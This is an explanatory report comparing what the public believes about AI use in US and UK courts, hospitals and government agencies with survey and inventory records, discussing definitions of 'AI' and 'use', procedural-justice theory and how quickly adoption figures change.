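# What the public believes about AI use in courts, hospitals and government, and what follows from those beliefs

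## What it means to misjudge an institution's use of AI

Courts, hospitals, clinics and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of their work, from searching case law to drafting a doctor's notes, but the people they serve often misjudge how much they use it. In US healthcare, for example, 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practice or being aware of it there, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February. In June, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that 16% of US adults believed a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care.

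The gap between 81 and 16 doesn't measure how mistaken the public is. A physician who asks a chatbot to summarise new research has used AI at work, but most of that physician's patients may never have received care that the summary affected. Both "AI" and "use" are hard to define, and they need definitions before anyone can call a belief about a hospital or a court mistaken.

### What counts as AI

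Surveys mostly let respondents decide what "AI" means. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the questionnaire behind the patient figure, spells out "artificial intelligence" but does not define it. Before the question about their own doctors, respondents answered questions about chatbots such as ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, also went through a list of medical tasks that AI might do, from scheduling appointments to reading scans. Respondents could easily have had quite different things in mind when asked about their doctors' use of AI.

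Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) also chose not to define AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, their survey of US federal judges. They listed 12 products, including ChatGPT and the AI research tool in the legal database Westlaw, and asked judges how often they used each one. One judge replied that the answer depended on the definition and asked whether text prediction would count. The American Medical Association gave physicians a list of 17 uses to tick.

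Where a definition does appear, it tends to be broad. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for US judges, describes AI as computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, often by machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. The guidelines usefully name generative AI separately. Predictive AI uses past data to score or classify cases, for example by warning a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis or flagging a benefit claim as possible fraud. Generative AI produces text, images or sound. Examples include chatbots on agency websites and AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and draft the notes.

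Predictive and generative systems also make different kinds of errors. A predictive system can give a bad score that staff may act on, while a generative system can invent things. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI memo did not exist.

People also call some software AI when it isn't. *Dispelling Myths About Artificial Intelligence for Government Service Delivery*, a guide for public agencies from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, gives three examples: sharing data between organisations, ordinary programs that repeat a fixed routine, and simple statistics such as averages. It illustrates the difference with a transport department that wants to know how many cars the country has. Adding up the states' registration records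 is not AI. Estimating the number of cars in towns with missing records, using a model that has learned how car numbers relate to population, is machine learning. Counting car roofs in satellite pictures takes deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind modern image recognition.

CDT suggests that agencies ask whether software makes assessments, predictions or judgments automatically, and whether it first needed training or tuning on other data. If both answers are yes, AI is probably involved. By this test, a program that applies a fixed income limit to benefit claims is not AI, although it may determine whether a family gets any money. A claimant who complains that "an AI turned me down" may therefore be right that a computer made the decision and mistaken only about whether it used AI.

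### What counts as use

"The court uses AI" can mean that a tool is available to the judges, that some of them have tried it, that they use it often, or that it shapes what they decide. Only the last is reliance, which is how far an AI system's output shapes an institution's decisions.

A hypothetical court pays for a legal database with an AI search feature and gives all 100 of its judges access. Sixty have tried the feature at least once, 20 use it every week, and five have at some point let its output shape a ruling. The claim "most judges in this court use AI" is true if "use" means having access to the feature or having tried it, but false if it means using it weekly or letting it shape a ruling.

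| Meaning of "use" | Judges who fit | "Most judges in this court use AI" |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is available | 100 | True |
| The judge has tried it | 60 | True |
| The judge uses it weekly | 20 | False |
| It has shaped a ruling | 5 | False |

Whether a belief about the court is wrong also depends on what "use" means. Someone who guesses that half the judges use AI has guessed too low if "use" means having tried it, and far too high if it means letting it shape rulings. A litigant probably cares more about the share of rulings that AI shapes than the share of judges who use it. Suppose each of the court's 100 judges decides 200 cases a year, and the five who let AI shape their rulings do so in ten cases each. Then AI shapes 50 of 20,000 rulings, or one in 400.

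Real respondents also have trouble with the word "use". Fifteen of the federal judges reported using at least one of the listed products and then, two questions later, said they don't use AI in their work. Seven of them used a product rarely and five monthly, which might explain the answer, but three used one every week. Jaitley and colleagues attribute the mismatch to oversight, infrequent use, or both. Some judges may also not count looking something up as "using AI" in the sense that matters to a court. The written comments include other unclear cases. One judge reads Google's AI answer when it appears in a search, and another uses no AI tools but hears research findings from a spouse who does. The survey did offer "inform decisions" and "make decisions" as separate answers, a distinction that headlines about AI in court tend to omit.

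Institutions also blur what "use" means. The 81% at the start of this section combines 72% of physicians who named at least one AI use in their practice with 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. AMA labels the total "any awareness or use", but describes it as use in the summary at the front of the same report and in its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). Counting the unsure physicians as users adds nine points. Reading 81% as the share of doctors who let AI guide treatment is a much larger error, since the most common use that physicians reported was summarising research and standards of care.

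*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells US federal agencies how to list their AI uses each year. Agencies must mark each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired, so the list includes systems still in development. OMB counts a use as deployed if the agency actively authorises it or uses it, so a tool that staff may use but mostly ignore is listed the same way as one they open every morning. Agencies may also report 20 everyday uses collectively, including drafting documents, planning routes with a map application and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency can therefore truthfully report that it uses AI even if AI has played no part in its decisions about citizens.

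### Overestimates, underestimates and not knowing

Perceived prevalence is how common people think AI use is in an institution. Someone overestimates AI use when they believe it is more common than the best records show, and underestimates it when they believe it is less common. Other people have no belief either way, which is a gap in knowledge and behaves differently from a wrong belief. It is a little unfair to call this gap an error, since a patient whose clinic never mentioned its software has no good way to know whether it uses AI.

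Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000), in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, distinguish uninformed people from misinformed people, who confidently hold wrong beliefs. They studied what Americans believed about welfare and found that confident wrong beliefs made it harder to teach people the correct facts. They also warned that widespread misinformation can lead the public to want policies it would not want if it knew the truth. Schulz and Nakamoto (2025), in *Understanding health knowledge failures*, apply the distinction to medicine and argue that being uncertain and being wrong affect people's judgments and decisions differently. If the same holds for beliefs about AI, a hospital that publishes a list of its AI tools should find it easier to inform patients who have never thought about the matter than to change the minds of those who are sure of a wrong belief.

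It is hard to tell from a survey how confident people are, though. Pew asked people to answer "to the best of your knowledge", which invites a guess, so a "no" can come from a patient who is certain or from one who hadn't heard of any AI being used.

One person can also overestimate AI use in one institution and underestimate it in another. Someone might overestimate it in courts by believing that judges routinely let software decide cases, yet assume that their doctor typed all the notes from last week's appointment. The second belief will often be an underestimate, because drafting notes is among the more common uses of AI that physicians report. These mistakes can occur together because robot judges make a good story, while patients have nothing to notice when software drafts notes in the background. If a survey asked this person how much "institutions" use AI, the two mistakes might cancel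 out and produce an answer close to the truth.

Beliefs also become outdated. The share of physicians naming at least one AI use nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, so a patient who estimated AI use correctly in 2023 and has kept the same estimate may now be underestimating it.

### Legitimacy, procedural justice and compliance

Wrong beliefs about AI matter mainly if they change how people behave. The main reason to expect that they do is the US psychologist Tom Tyler's work on why people obey authorities.

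In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler (1990) examined whether people obey because they weigh penalties and rewards (the instrumental view) or because they think obeying is right (the normative view). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about the police, the courts and their own law-breaking, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He concluded that people comply more because they believe the authorities are legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment. Perceived legitimacy here means the belief that an institution has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. Compliance means doing what it decides, orders or advises.

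The evidence depends on people admitting their own offences, which is a weakness. In the first round, all 1,575 respondents said that they had never shoplifted, and Tyler had to add finer grades of "almost never" to get any variation. It is also possible that law-abiding people think better of courts. Interviewing the same people twice reduces that worry but doesn't remove it.

On this account, legitimacy comes largely from procedural justice, which is how fair people think a decision-making process is, regardless of the outcome. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide it into four parts: voice (the chance to give your side before the decision), neutrality (applying the rules consistently and without prejudice), respect for people's dignity and rights, and trust that the authority means well and explains itself honestly. In research they review, about 30% of people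 who called the police for help reported a bad outcome, yet callers judged the police mainly by how fairly they had handled the request. *Dispelling three myths about public trust in the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, supports this view. Among people with direct experience of a court case, 35% came away with less confidence in the courts and 14% with more, and their complaints were about procedure and jargon rather than staff.

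A belief that AI is involved could affect each of the four. Litigants who think that software wrote the ruling may conclude that nobody read their statement, and feel that they had no voice and were shown little respect. They may trust the court less if they learn about the software afterwards from someone else. The court could seem more or less neutral, because some people expect a machine to be free of a judge's prejudices and others expect it to have absorbed them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI making judicial decisions, but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities than among the majority. So a false belief that AI decides cases would not necessarily make a court seem less legitimate to everyone, and might make it seem more legitimate to some.

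Tyler's theory also concerns human authorities, and it isn't obvious how it applies to software. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which an experimenter treated students at the University of California, Berkeley, rudely. The students' self-esteem fell when the experimenter wore a Berkeley sweater but not when the sweater was from Stanford, which suggests that unfair treatment matters most when it comes from one's own group. Impersonal treatment by software may hurt less because software belongs to no group, or people may feel that their own community couldn't be bothered to send a person.

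Underestimating a court's use of AI does a different kind of harm, because people can lose a chance to contest a ruling without losing faith in the court. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) sets out the principle that when an AI's output supports a judicial decision, the process behind it, including the prompt, must be transparent and open to challenge. A litigant who doesn't suspect that AI was involved will not think to ask for the prompt.

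Beliefs about AI probably affect compliance more in a clinic than in a courtroom. A court can fine someone who ignores its order, whatever that person thinks of the judge's software, while a doctor mostly has to persuade. Tyler and Mentovich report that, in interviews, patients who thought their doctor treated them fairly were more willing to accept the recommended treatment, and that how the doctor dealt with them in person mattered especially. A patient who suspects that a program chose the tablets might not take them. An AI scribe could make patients more willing to follow advice if it lets the doctor stop typing and look at them.

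## Records of how much courts, hospitals and governments use AI

The best records of AI use show how many judges have tried an AI tool, how many hospitals run one, or how many systems agencies have listed, but not how many rulings, appointments or benefit decisions AI shaped. Most of the detailed figures come from the United States and may not hold elsewhere.

### Courts

The most carefully gathered figures on judges come from the survey of US federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues. Daniel Linna, who led the research, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, as far as the team knew, it was the first study of AI use to draw a random sample of these judges. The team picked 502 judges at random from a list of 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. It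 received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%.

Of those 112 judges, 69 (61.6%) had used at least one of the 12 listed products in their work. Most of the 69 used them only monthly or rarely. Among all 112 judges, 22.4% used them weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely. Westlaw's AI research tool was the most widely used. It had been used by 38.4% of the judges, and 5.4% used it every day. ChatGPT came next at 28.6%, with no daily users.

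Among the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, legal research was the most common use of AI, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five said that AI informs their decisions, and two said that they use it to "make decisions", which the questionnaire did not explain. Jaitley and colleagues combine these two answers with preparing questions for hearings in a "decision making" category that covers 12 judges (10.9%). At least five of the 12 had only prepared questions, so the category overstates how many federal judges use AI to decide cases.

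The judges were chosen at random, but most never replied, so the result may still be biased. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply uses AI, the share of users among those asked is 14%, and if all of them do, it is 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the team's margin of error of nine percentage points covers only chance in which judges were selected. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to answer, but those who use it may have been reluctant to reply. Several who did reply mentioned recent publicity about false material in other judges' opinions, and one wrote that publishing invented citations would be grounds to consider resigning.

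Judges also reported on their staff's use of AI. About 40% said that others in their chambers use it for legal research, ten points more than said they do so themselves, and 45% said that their staff don't use AI at work. Some said they didn't know. One judge in five formally bans AI in chambers, and clerks who break that rule are unlikely to tell the judge. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to over-report it, which seems right. Clerks do much of the research and drafting behind rulings, so their use of AI matters to litigants, but the figures for it may be the least reliable in the survey.

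Most American judges sit in state courts, where the evidence is thinner. *Courts remain slow to AI adoption* (Warren, 2025) reports a survey of state courts by the Thomson Reuters Institute and a group run with the National Center for State Courts. About 17% of respondents said their court had adopted generative AI, and another 17% said it planned to within a year. More than two-thirds said their court did not allow AI for court business. These are percentages of respondents, so a court with many respondents counts many times. Thomson Reuters sells AI research tools to courts, including Westlaw's, so it has a commercial interest in presenting courts as slow to adopt AI.

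A court that bans AI may still use it. More than 80% of the respondents said that their courts use systems for electronic filing and for managing cases and documents, and Warren notes that most such systems use some AI to sort documents. A clerk could therefore truthfully tell a survey that the court forbids AI while using software that contains it.

Public records give a better view of individual courts. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a story by the news organisation CalMatters, reports that roughly a dozen of the 51 California courts that had answered CalMatters' records requests said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a product from the company Learned Hand under a contract worth about $314,000. The product combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google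 to do the work of a law clerk. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said that six judges and their research attorneys were mainly using it for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that a judge may issue before a hearing.

It is less clear whether the court has used the tool on a live case. A spokesperson told CalMatters that testers use motions that judges have already decided, and that the court is months or years from adopting such a tool. However, the contract allows tests on live cases and describes how use could expand to criminal, family and probate cases. The court refused to say whether plaintiffs know about the tests. The Riverside County court, which is testing the same product, has given seven attorneys access for research memos and says that they don't draft tentative rulings with it. The California evidence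 therefore indicates that a few judges are trying AI drafting, but it doesn't establish whether AI has written any rulings in Los Angeles.

China has promoted AI in its courts much more actively. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court told lower courts to build AI into their handling of cases, but barred AI from deciding cases in place of judges. The order is good evidence of official ambition, but it doesn't show how many judges rely on the software.

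### Hospitals and doctors

US hospitals have better records of AI use than courts because the federal government has paid for a regular survey of hospitals' computer systems since 2008. The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, sends the survey to the chief executive of every hospital and asks that the person who knows most about health IT, usually the chief information officer, fill it in. Just over half of hospitals reply, a much higher rate than in the survey of judges. Analysts weight the answers to represent all hospitals by size, ownership, region and other features.

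Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used these answers to estimate that 71% of hospitals ran predictive AI through their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was predicting how ill an inpatient might become, but use grew fastest in office work. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. About 43% of all hospitals used it for billing in 2024.

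The 71% also includes software that many people wouldn't call AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found from the same year's answers that 52% of hospitals used machine learning in their records and another 16% used only other statistical models. One such model is APACHE IV, a score that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. It makes predictions and its designers tuned it on data from past patients, so it arguably passes CDT's test for AI. But a patient who says their hospital doesn't use AI, when it uses only scores like this, is at worst mistaken about what the term covers.

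The newest figures are from the 2,203 hospitals that answered the 2025 survey. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81% of hospitals used some AI, 77% generative AI and 69% predictive AI. AI scribes were the most common application, at 73% of hospitals, followed by predicting inpatients' risks, at 70%. Hospitals also used AI to help interpret medical images (55%), to write messages in patients' online portals (42%) and for discharge summaries (34%). Hospitals that used any AI used it for about nine of the 16 applications listed.

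The reported share of hospitals using predictive AI integrated with their health records fell from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. This more likely reflects differences in method than one in five of the hospitals with such systems abandoning them. The 2025 questionnaire asked separately about AI inside and outside the records, and Richwine and colleagues count "don't know" as not using AI, whereas Chang and colleagues drop those answers. The hospitals' answers, like the judges', are also a little inconsistent. In 2025, 1,712 hospitals ticked at least one predictive task, although only 1,605 had said that they used predictive AI.

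A hospital counts as a user whether AI runs on one ward or on all of them, so the percentages don't directly measure a patient's chance of encountering it. In 2024, 96% of large hospitals used predictive AI but only 59% of small ones did. Because large hospitals treat more people, the share of patients whose hospital has predictive AI is probably higher than the share of hospitals that have it, which was 71%. Only 37% of independent hospitals used it, so a patient at a small independent hospital could easily be at one without it.

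Doctors report using AI less for particular tasks than the hospital figures suggest. The AMA's survey from early 2026 found that 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to document visits, charts or billing codes, and 17% to help with diagnosis. The 28% for documentation is far below the 73% of hospitals that had AI scribes. Part of the gap exists because only 24% of the surveyed physicians worked in a hospital practice, and the rest is probably because hospitals can buy scribes that many of their doctors never use. The 28% is a better guide to what patients experience, although it covers more than scribes.

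Physicians chose whether to take part in the AMA survey, the report gives no response rate, and nobody checked their answers against what their practices had installed. Of the 1,692 participants, 1,342 answered the question about use, and 72% of those named at least one use. If none of the other 350 uses AI, the share drops to 57%. The 2026 results also include people who completed only part of the survey, whom earlier rounds left out, and the survey listed 17 uses instead of 15. These changes could account for a few points of the rise from 48% in 2024 to 72%, but hardly for most of it.

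Hospitals and doctors each know about only some of the AI in use. A chief information officer knows which systems the hospital has bought, but not whether a doctor checks a drug dose with a chatbot on a private phone. There are signs that this happens. More than three-quarters of the physicians surveyed used AI for personal purposes at least weekly, and 71% were worried about patient privacy when using AI tools that their institution had not provided, against 42% for tools that it had. Doctors, in turn, may not notice the software that flags a patient for a follow-up call or predicts who will miss an appointment. Combining the two surveys gives a slightly fuller picture, but both probably miss some use.

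### Government agencies

Governments publish lists of their AI systems instead of surveying staff. The largest is the US inventory that the Office of Management and Budget compiles, which has 3,611 entries for 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most entries. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the think tank Brookings, the Department of Justice listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, Veterans Affairs 166 in health and medicine, and the Social Security Administration 17 that help deliver services or process benefits.

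Many of these entries describe software that isn't in regular use. Among entries whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or still in development. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 entries, about half the total, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and had already retired about 9%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Saying that the US government "uses AI in 3,600 ways" therefore roughly doubles the true number, even if pilots count as use.

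Reports differ on how fast the list is growing. Global Government Forum gave a rise of 105%, from 1,757 entries in 2024, and Brookings gave 69%. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which fits Brookings' percentage, although the magazine describes the increase as "more than double". The 2024 totals most likely differ because agencies added entries after OMB first published that year's list. NASA's entries also jumped from 18 to 425, but a NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, including adding research projects, and that its actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, and starting from 2,133, the rise is about 51%, and some of that is presumably due to better reporting too.

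The 445 entries that agencies classed as "high-impact" are the most relevant to someone worried about machines deciding claims. They are the closest the inventory comes to measuring reliance on AI, because the label applies only when AI output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Brookings matched entries across years and found 32 that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer flagged in 2025. For more than half of them, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis of a decision. Nine belonged to the Department of Justice and served law enforcement, including tools that sort threats reported to the FBI.

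Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether AI is the principal basis of a decision, because AI often informs a person who then decides. It would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the process. That broader test would surely give a number higher than 445, though nobody has counted. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lack some of the risk information that OMB requires, so outsiders can't easily check the agencies' classifications.

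The number of entries is a poor way to compare how much AI agencies use. A chatbot available to thousands of employees can be a single entry. Eric Ueland of OMB said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. The Small Business Administration, meanwhile, listed seven uses that its officials said were nowhere near full implementation.

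The list also has known gaps. It leaves out the Department of Defense, parts of the intelligence community, and AI that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, deployed in other agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the tax agency's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were under contract to help build criminal cases. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. An agency may therefore use AI even if the list shows none.

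Registers in other countries cover different things. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, so it leaves out much of the office software that is common on the American list. The Dutch government's algorithm register opened in December 2022 and was voluntary at first. It includes algorithms that follow fixed rules, which most definitions of AI would exclude. A long Dutch list could reflect heavy use of AI, conscientious reporting by officials or a broad definition, and you can't tell which from the total alone.

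### How quickly the figures age

Accurate figures on hospitals' use of generative AI can quickly go out of date. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health records in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, so they expected about half of hospitals to have it by the end of 2025. When their paper came out in December 2025, the next survey had already closed, and its comparable figure was 61%. The 2024 figure was therefore about half the current share by the time it was published. Comparing it with the 77% that Richwine and colleagues report for all generative AI would overstate the growth, because the 77% includes tools outside the health record.

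Other measures of AI use have risen almost as fast. The share of physicians using AI to summarise research rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in early 2026. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later, though some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting.

The court figures are the most out of date. The state survey appeared in June 2025, and if every court that planned to adopt generative AI within a year had done so, its 17% would have risen to 34% by mid-2026. The federal judges answered in December 2025, when 38% of them already used AI daily or weekly outside work. Those judges were also more likely to use it in their chambers, so there was plenty of room for growth. The court percentages are therefore probably too low for late 2026. Higher use wouldn't show how often AI shapes a ruling, since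 judges may use research tools more without letting AI draft anything.

### Use by institution and task

The table gives the most recent figure for each task. The percentages have different bases, so the same percentage for hospitals and judges doesn't mean that AI use is equally common in both groups.

| Institution | Task | Reported use | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Any listed AI tool, at least rarely | 61.6% of judges | December 2025 | Jaitley and colleagues |
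| US federal courts | Any listed AI tool, weekly or daily | 22.4% of judges | December 2025 | Jaitley and colleagues |
| US federal courts | Legal research | 30.0% of judges | December 2025 | Jaitley and colleagues |
| US federal courts | Reviewing documents | 15.5% of judges | December 2025 | Jaitley and colleagues |
| US federal courts | Informing decisions | 4.5% of judges | December 2025 | Jaitley and colleagues |
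| US federal courts | Drafting filed documents | 1.8% of judges | December 2025 | Jaitley and colleagues |
| US state courts | Any generative AI | 17% of respondents | Published June 2025 | Warren |
| US hospitals | Any AI | 81% of hospitals | April to October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| US hospitals | AI scribes | 73% of hospitals | April to October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| US hospitals | Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% of hospitals | April to October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
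| US hospitals | Interpreting medical images | 55% of hospitals | April to October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| US hospitals | Billing | 53% of hospitals | April to October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| US hospitals | Recommending treatments | 41% of hospitals | April to October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| US physicians | At least one listed use | 72% of physicians | January to February 2026 | AMA |
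| US physicians | Summarising research and standards of care | 39% of physicians | January to February 2026 | AMA |
| US physicians | Documenting visits, charts or billing codes | 28% of physicians | January to February 2026 | AMA |
| US physicians | Help with diagnosis | 17% of physicians | January to February 2026 | AMA |
| US federal agencies | All listed uses, including planned and retired | About 3,600 entries | 2025 | Brookings |
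| US federal agencies | High-impact uses | 445 entries | 2025 | Brookings |
| US Department of Justice | Law enforcement | 170 entries | 2025 | Brookings |
| US Social Security Administration | Service delivery and benefits | 17 entries | 2025 | Brookings |

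## Surveys of what people believe about institutional AI use

Healthcare is the easiest area in which to compare beliefs about AI with the records, because surveys have asked patients about their own doctors. Surveys about government mostly ask whether people have heard of a particular use of AI. The few polls about courts are small or come from companies with a commercial interest.

### Hospitals and doctors

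Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor or other provider had "ever used artificial intelligence (AI) as part of your healthcare". 16% said yes, 37% said no, and 46% were not sure. The survey's margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

Pew didn't check the answers against medical records, so any estimate of how many are wrong is rough. In the AMA's survey from early 2026, 28% of physicians used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes. If patients saw physicians at random, someone who had seen one would have a 28% chance of having seen a physician who uses AI this way, and someone who had seen three would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.72³). The chance that AI was used in a patient's care is lower because some of these physicians won't use it at every visit, but higher because AI also reads scans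 and drafts messages. The true share is probably well above 16%, so many of the 37% who said no are probably wrong. Others will be right, especially those who seldom see a doctor.

Yam and colleagues found that 25% of people with a postgraduate degree said a provider had used AI, against 11% of those with a high school diploma or less. The two groups were about equally likely to be unsure (48% and 46%). By subtraction, roughly 27% of the postgraduates and 43% of the least educated group said no. Postgraduates may be better at noticing AI, or they may go to larger hospitals, which have more of it. Pew's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

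People who said yes often had only a vague idea of what the AI did. Of these 607 respondents, 22% said they understood extremely or very well how providers had used it, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all well. So only about 3.5% of all US adults think a provider has used AI in their care and say they understand well how it was used.

In the same survey, 1,306 respondents had used a chatbot for a medical reason, such as working out what was causing a symptom. That is more than twice the number who thought a provider had used AI in their care. Some patients may think of medical AI mainly as something they use at home.

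Older Americans are even less certain. In April 2024 AARP, a US organisation for people aged 50 and over, surveyed 1,021 adults in that age group from a panel designed to represent them. AARP first told them that AI helps to diagnose patients, develop drugs and transcribe medical documents, then asked whether any of their providers used AI in their practice. AARP's *AI in Health Care* (2024) reported that 75% were unsure.

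AARP (2026) reports that the share who said yes rose from 8% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, when about 60% still didn't know. The share who were unsure fell by about 15 points, so the change is larger than AARP suggests when it describes awareness as having barely moved. Most of the people who left the unsure group seem to have moved to yes, since the share who said no or didn't answer grew only from about 17% to about 21%. Physicians also reported more AI use over the same period, so older adults' beliefs are at least moving in the same direction as physicians' reported use.

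AARP gives no sample size or dates with the 2026 figures. A companion AARP article (2026) describes interviews with 1,031 adults from the same panel in February 2026, and the figures may come from those interviews.

Only 9% of the older adults said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care. At least half of those who think their provider uses AI must therefore have noticed it themselves, heard about it elsewhere or assumed it.

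Their guesses about what the AI does look sensible, though, and mostly match the office work that hospitals report. Of those who thought their provider used AI, 69% thought it worked as a scribe, 55% thought it wrote messages in their patient portal, and 50% thought it created discharge instructions or care plans. Among US hospitals that used any AI in 2025, about 90% had AI scribes, 52% used AI for portal messages, and 42% used it for discharge summaries. The order is the same, but the comparison is loose because many respondents probably had a doctor's office in mind, not a hospital.

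A British poll found a much higher level of belief, largely because it asked a different question. *The Invisible Algorithm* (2026), by the market research company Censuswide, reports that 45% of 2,000 UK adults surveyed in late April 2026 believed AI was helping to deliver healthcare in the UK, including in the National Health Service (NHS). Censuswide doesn't separate the other 55% into those who didn't believe this and those who weren't sure.

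The correct answer to Censuswide's question is yes. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body that studies data and AI, lists software that assesses cancer risk among the technologies already in use. The 55% were therefore all either underestimating the use of AI or unsure about it. Their answers don't show what they would say about their own doctor, because someone may well believe that the NHS uses AI on X-rays and that their own GP has never used it.

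### Government agencies and the police

The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey also provides the strongest evidence on government. The institute ran it with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI. The research organisation NatCen invited 5,650 members of its randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 (62%) answered between 25 October and 24 November 2024. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, respondents read a definition of AI before answering questions about particular uses. This left them less room than Pew's respondents had to picture different things.

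Only 18% of UK adults had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits such as Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. By contrast, 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing. Awareness was highest for driverless cars, at 93%, although the institute describes them as not yet part of everyday life. The benefits software was already in use, so awareness seems to depend more on news coverage than on whether an institution uses the technology. Awareness of benefit and loan software hadn't risen noticeably since the institute's previous survey, in 2022/23.

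People who have heard of a use may differ widely in how common they think it is. Among the 90% who knew about police facial recognition, one person may imagine cameras scanning every high street and another a single trial in one city. Most of the 82% who hadn't heard of benefits software were uninformed in Kuklinski and colleagues' sense, so they had no wrong belief to correct.

Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* reports a poll in which 75% of 1,000 UK adults couldn't name a single way the government currently uses AI. Naming a use unprompted is harder than recognising one in a survey question, and many of the 75% would presumably have recognised police facial recognition. The poll was commissioned by Appian, a software company that sells process automation. Appian argues that too much government AI consists of add-on tools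 that the public never sees, so the result suits its sales pitch.

The largest survey of how widely people think generative AI is used appears in *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025). The polling company YouGov questioned 12,217 people online in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US between 5 June and 15 July 2025. The samples matched each country by age, gender, region and political leaning, but they came from panels that people mostly choose to join. Respondents said how often they thought each of 12 groups used generative AI. On average, 41% answered "always" or "often" and 15% "rarely" or "never".

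The 41% is a poor guide to beliefs about public institutions, because technology and media companies pull it up. "Always" or "often" reached 68% for social media companies, 67% for search engine companies and 51% for news media. The other nine groups average about 34%. They include the three that matter most here:

| Group | "Often" | "Sometimes" | "Don't know" | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
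| National government | 25% | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| Law enforcement | 20% | 26% | 27% | 27% |
| Healthcare professionals | 22% | 32% | 22% | 24% |

Another 13% answered "rarely" for law enforcement, and the same share did for healthcare, so at most 14% can have answered "always" for law enforcement and at most 11% for healthcare. The combined share for "always" and "often" is therefore between 20% and 34% for law enforcement and between 22% and 33% for healthcare professionals, both below the average for all 12 groups. The government's share is less certain but was probably in the thirties, since Simon and colleagues say that most sectors outside media and technology scored about the same as ordinary people, who scored 36%.

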